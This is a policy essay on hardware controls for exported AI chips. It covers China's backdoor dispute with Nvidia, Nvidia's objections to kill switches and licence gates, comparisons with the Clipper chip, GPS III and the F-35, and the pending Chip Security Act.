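The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China, with performance low enough to satisfy the US export rules of the time. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and agreed in mid-July to let sales resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risk of back doors in the H20 and hand over supporting documents.

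The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly said that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It didn't identify a suspicious circuit or piece of code. Earlier that year, Representative Bill Foster had told Reuters something similar, that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts had agreed. Foster was also planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting. So a US proposal was enough to make the Chinese regulator suspicious before any law required a mechanism for tracking or disabling chips.

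Nvidia denied the accusation at once and set out its position in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had already demanded convincing proof. It is hard to see what proof Nvidia could have offered, because even complete design files, matched to the chips under a microscope, would not have shown what firmware Nvidia might sign a year later.

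Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Two months later, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), Nvidia had not sold any there.

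Beijing relented in the summer of 2026. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Beijing might let companies including Alibaba and ByteDance buy about 200,000 H200s, less than half of what Chinese firms had requested. The analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training capacity while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

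A shortage of computing power explains this change better than fear of back doors does, and the wish to help domestic chipmakers explains much of the earlier resistance. Nvidia makes both the H20 and the H200, and it is not publicly known to have given any new technical guarantee before Beijing let the H200 in. The fear may still have been sincere, since a government can believe that a chip might contain a back door, decide that it needs some anyway, and limit the number.

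Chinese users seem less worried than their regulators. They have requested more than 400,000 H200s, and some are buying on the black market, where the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips has climbed to $2.8 million, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Leong (2026) reported from procurement records in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* that even a university with close ties to military research obtained H200s.

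These buyers may not believe the back doors exist, may think an isolated network deals with the problem, or may have nothing better to buy. The purchases don't show which of these is true, but they suggest that a buyer with no good alternative will accept a chip without hardware-fixed limits. The limits are more likely to affect sales where buyers can choose between suppliers, which will become more common as Chinese chips improve.

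### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". When researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies rushed to remove them. They would be unable to remove a flaw that the law required and the factory had built into the wiring. Attackers would have the chip's whole life to find a way in, and if they succeeded, they might be able to stop many machines at once. Nvidia points out that its processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as data centres.

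Security engineers try to use several layers of protection so that no single failure can shut down a system, but a kill switch is a single point of failure by design. The user also has no say in how it is used. NVIDIA compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Much of this applies to a licence gate. Nobody can patch a fixed gate, and the office that signs licences is a single point of failure even if every gate works. A cyberattack or legal dispute that closed the office for longer than a licence lasts would stop chips around the world, except for any computation that a baseline protected.

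The risk from hackers depends more on the design. A thief with the key to a remote "off" command could disable every chip, but a thief with a licence key could only keep chips running. The policy key in the example permission table can also change rules within fixed ranges, so a thief could push each rule to its strictest setting. This is another reason to choose ranges that leave the chip useful at both ends. With those precautions, a stolen policy key is a bigger problem for the regulator than for the owner.

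The limit's permanence also protects the buyer, because the vendor can't turn a hardwired gate into a monitoring tool. Nvidia's denial of remote controls applies to its chips as they are now. Someone could still add one later through signed firmware, but a fixed limit could prevent that.

Nvidia would rather offer software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". Its Fleet Intelligence tool shows how consent can become less meaningful. According to Newsroom America, the tool let customers monitor their own chips when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce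 Department.

Customers know about the tool, so it isn't a back door. But a neocloud that doesn't want it now has to give up new Nvidia chips or break its agreement. Nvidia didn't need new silicon to make this change, and no limit on a signing key would have prevented it. Buyers who want protection against such new conditions need it in their contracts as well as their chips.

### How far the Clipper comparison holds

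Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had a secret key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other with an office in the Treasury. During a call, the chip also sent the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's secret key. Investigators with legal authority could collect both halves, recover the conversation key and listen.

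The Clipper chip divided authority between two parties, as a governed AI chip with two keys would. But the division only limited who could use the power to access private conversations. The comparison fails on the fear of spying, because a restrict-only policy key gives no such access, no matter how many people hold it or how badly they behave.

Nvidia is right that researchers found flaws in Clipper, though the best-known one hurt the government more than the user. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked the extra block with only a 16-bit checksum. With 65,536 possible checksums, someone could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 40 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment. The two callers could then use Clipper's encryption without giving investigators a way to listen. A licence gate could have a similar flaw that let owners compute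 without permission, but it could also have one that hurt the owner by stopping the chip.

Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones. The encryption algorithm was secret until 1998, so customers couldn't check it. A chipmaker could avoid that mistake by publishing the circuits that limit each key. Some customers might still refuse any chip for which a government holds a key, even if the key can't be used to read anything.

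A parking brake that the dealer can set remotely is a better comparison than the Clipper chip. The dealer can't use the brake to read the driver's letters or steer the car into a wall, but the driver still can't leave without the dealer's agreement. Proving that the remote control does nothing else wouldn't resolve that objection. To resolve it, the dealer would have to let the driver keep some minimum use of the car, as a baseline ruleset does for a chip's buyer.

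### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act could determine what kind of control foreign buyers encounter first, although it is an anti-smuggling bill and doesn't mention two-key chips. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had diverted a chip to a forbidden destination.

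Commerce would need to choose only one of several kinds of mechanism, and one option, audits at the customer's site, might not change the chip at all. The strictest option would make each GPU signal its location when it came online. That wouldn't fit the spirit of a restrict-only key, because the chip would be sending out information about its owner.

The deadline also affects which techniques Commerce can require. The committee's text calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. CNAS estimates that a new governance architecture would take more than a year to develop, so Commerce's first requirements will have to rely on audits, software, firmware or features that chips already have. If Commerce picks firmware, the first governed chips that foreign buyers use will have limits the vendor can change by signing new firmware.

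The committee's definition sets no upper limit on what a mechanism may do. Firmware that reported a chip's country would qualify under it, and so would firmware that also reported the owner's workload. The final law or Commerce's regulations could ban workload reporting. But even a clear legal ban would protect foreign buyers less than a chip without the wiring to report workloads, because Congress could repeal the ban without asking them.

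The semiconductor industry has objected mainly on practical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association questioned whether the tracking requirements were feasible and called them "new, untested". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said in conversation that the company could meet the requirements, but that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

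Foster is not a neutral source, but the two accounts are compatible. A company can know how to make a chip report its location without having tested the system on millions of chips held by people trying to cheat it.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* sets out the commercial objection that foreign governments may buy elsewhere if they distrust chips with tracking features. That would work against the US government's aim of having the world rely on American AI technology, and the chips bought instead would be out of reach of any American safeguard. The objection is plausible, and the H20 dispute gives it some support, but China had other reasons to turn away from Nvidia. Companies in friendly countries may be more willing to accept such features.

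The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that the Act is one of three bills in the group and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On the day of the endorsement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

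Another bill in the group, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If it passes, the lawful foreign buyers of the best American chips will mostly be in allied and neutral countries in Europe, the Gulf, Southeast Asia and elsewhere. These buyers generally have less reason than Chinese buyers to suspect sabotage in the factory, but they still have reason to worry about what the US government might order later.

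Foster wants to go further than location checks. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), a talk for AI safety researchers, he proposed time-limited licences for chips and international cooperation on licensing them. He now plans a bill for the new year requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence before they could connect. A restrict-only licence gate would suit this well. It wouldn't have to report a location, so it could ease buyers' fear of being watched, but it would make their fear of being cut off much more immediate.

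Governance researchers have thought harder than lawmakers about limiting such mechanisms, though FlexHEG's designers doubt that early versions could restrict future updates. Nvidia opposes hardwired controls altogether, so there is little pressure to build a compromise in which a vendor accepts a licence gate in exchange for hardware that prevents wider powers.

### GPS III and the F-35

The United States has at least once given up a remote control to reassure foreign users. It used to add deliberate errors to civilian GPS signals, a practice called Selective Availability, which could throw off a receiver's position by up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, but the satellites could still do it, so users had only a promise that it would not resume. In September 2007, the White House announced that the Defense Department would buy its next generation of satellites,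 GPS III, without the feature.

The White House acknowledged that the hardware limit wouldn't make GPS noticeably better, because the deliberate errors had already stopped. The purpose was to remove an uncertainty that had worried civilian users around the world. So a government with strong reasons to keep the ability to add errors thought users would value a hardware limit more than a policy of not adding them.

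The limit did not reach orbit until the first GPS III satellite launched in December 2018, more than eleven years after the announcement. Even with the limit, the US military could still deny GPS signals in a particular region, as Clinton had pointed out in 2000. European governments weren't reassured enough to depend on GPS, and before the end of 2007 they had agreed to spend public money on their own system, Galileo. China completed its BeiDou network in 2020. These projects show that a major power may want its own system even after a rival gives up a way to interfere, though both also had industrial and military motives, so they don't show that the GPS decision failed.

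The GPS decision is also a poor precedent for a key that can only restrict use. An ordinary GPS receiver only receives signals, so its user has no reason to fear that the satellites are collecting data. Users feared worse service, and the government responded by giving up the ability to degrade it. A signer with a restrict-only key would keep the power to withhold service and give up other powers instead. The nearest equivalent to GPS III is a chip with a generous baseline of permitted use that no signer can withdraw.

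The problem for buyers of the F-35 fighter was dependence on a supplier. In March 2025, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. European politicians and commentators began to ask whether Washington could also ground the F-35s it had sold to allies. The Pentagon office that runs the programme answered that the aircraft has no kill switch. Switzerland's defence ministry, which had ordered some of the jets, also said nobody could block them remotely, but acknowledged that they relied on the United States for secure communications and satellite navigation.

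The denials may well be true, but they did not address most of the problem. An F-35 needs spare parts, software updates and data files about enemy radars and missiles, and most foreign operators depend on the United States for much of this. If the United States cut off these supplies, the aircraft would gradually become less useful, even without a kill switch.

Buyers drew different conclusions. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, cited the unpredictability of the United States as a reason to reconsider buying the F-35. Denmark ordered another 16 in October 2025, in a year when the American president was demanding control of Greenland, a Danish territory. Denmark already flew the F-35, so switching would have been expensive, and it presumably judged the aircraft better than the alternatives despite some political risk.

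Owners of AI chips depend on suppliers in the same way. They need drivers, replacement parts and eventually new chips, and a limit on a signing key doesn't oblige anyone to provide these. A licence adds a dependence that can take effect much faster. An air force could probably keep some aircraft flying for months without American support, but a chip with a seven-day licence and no baseline would stop within a week. A buyer that accepts depending on a supplier for parts and support because it has time to find another may reasonably refuse such a licence.

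### Which fears hardware can answer

Hardware limits help most with buyers' fear that the rules will change after they buy a chip. They should therefore appeal to a cloud company in a friendly country, which probably trusts the chip when it arrives but can't predict American politics over the next five years. The limits protect only the chips the company already owns, and the vendor can still change its contracts, as Nvidia did with Fleet Intelligence.

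Whether the limits reassure a buyer worried about spying depends on what it has to lose and whether it can inspect the chips. A company that rents out thousands of chips could pay for inspections or rely on an auditor. An AI developer with extremely valuable weights has a harder problem, because inspecting a sample could easily miss the one altered chip that leaked them, so it would still want its own network controls. A small buyer would have to rely on larger customers' inspections, which could miss tampering aimed at its own delivery.

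Fixed limits help against undisclosed functions that someone might add after the sale, but they don't reveal functions the factory has hidden in the silicon, which are a large part of what China says it fears. A proof about the published design would do little to reassure a rival state that suspects the factory. Aarne and Petrie's paired processors would suit such a state better, though it may prefer to make its own chips.

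Buyers would still fear being cut off, since the policy key exists to make a cut-off possible. A baseline would largely remove this fear for a company that runs existing models, but not for a developer of frontier models or a rival state that wants to build its own models. The rival state might accept the mechanism only as part of a treaty that put its competitors' chips under the same restriction and gave it a share in the policy key.

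| Fear | Cloud company in a friendly country | Developer of frontier models | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Mostly answered, with inspection | Partly answered; one altered chip may be enough | Hardly answered without its own processor |
| Undisclosed functions | Answered for later additions | Answered for later additions | Hardly answered |
| Being cut off | Answered only by a usable baseline | Not answered | Not answered by hardware alone |
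| Changed rules | Answered for chips it owns | Answered for chips it owns | Answered only if it trusts the silicon |

These are judgments about what a careful buyer should conclude, and real buyers may care more about price and delivery dates. A vendor could test this by offering the same accelerator in two versions, one with firmware licensing and the other with a wired gate and fixed limits on both keys. If the second version cost 5% more ($1,500 on a $30,000 chip), the vendor could see from the orders how many buyers thought the limits were worth the money.
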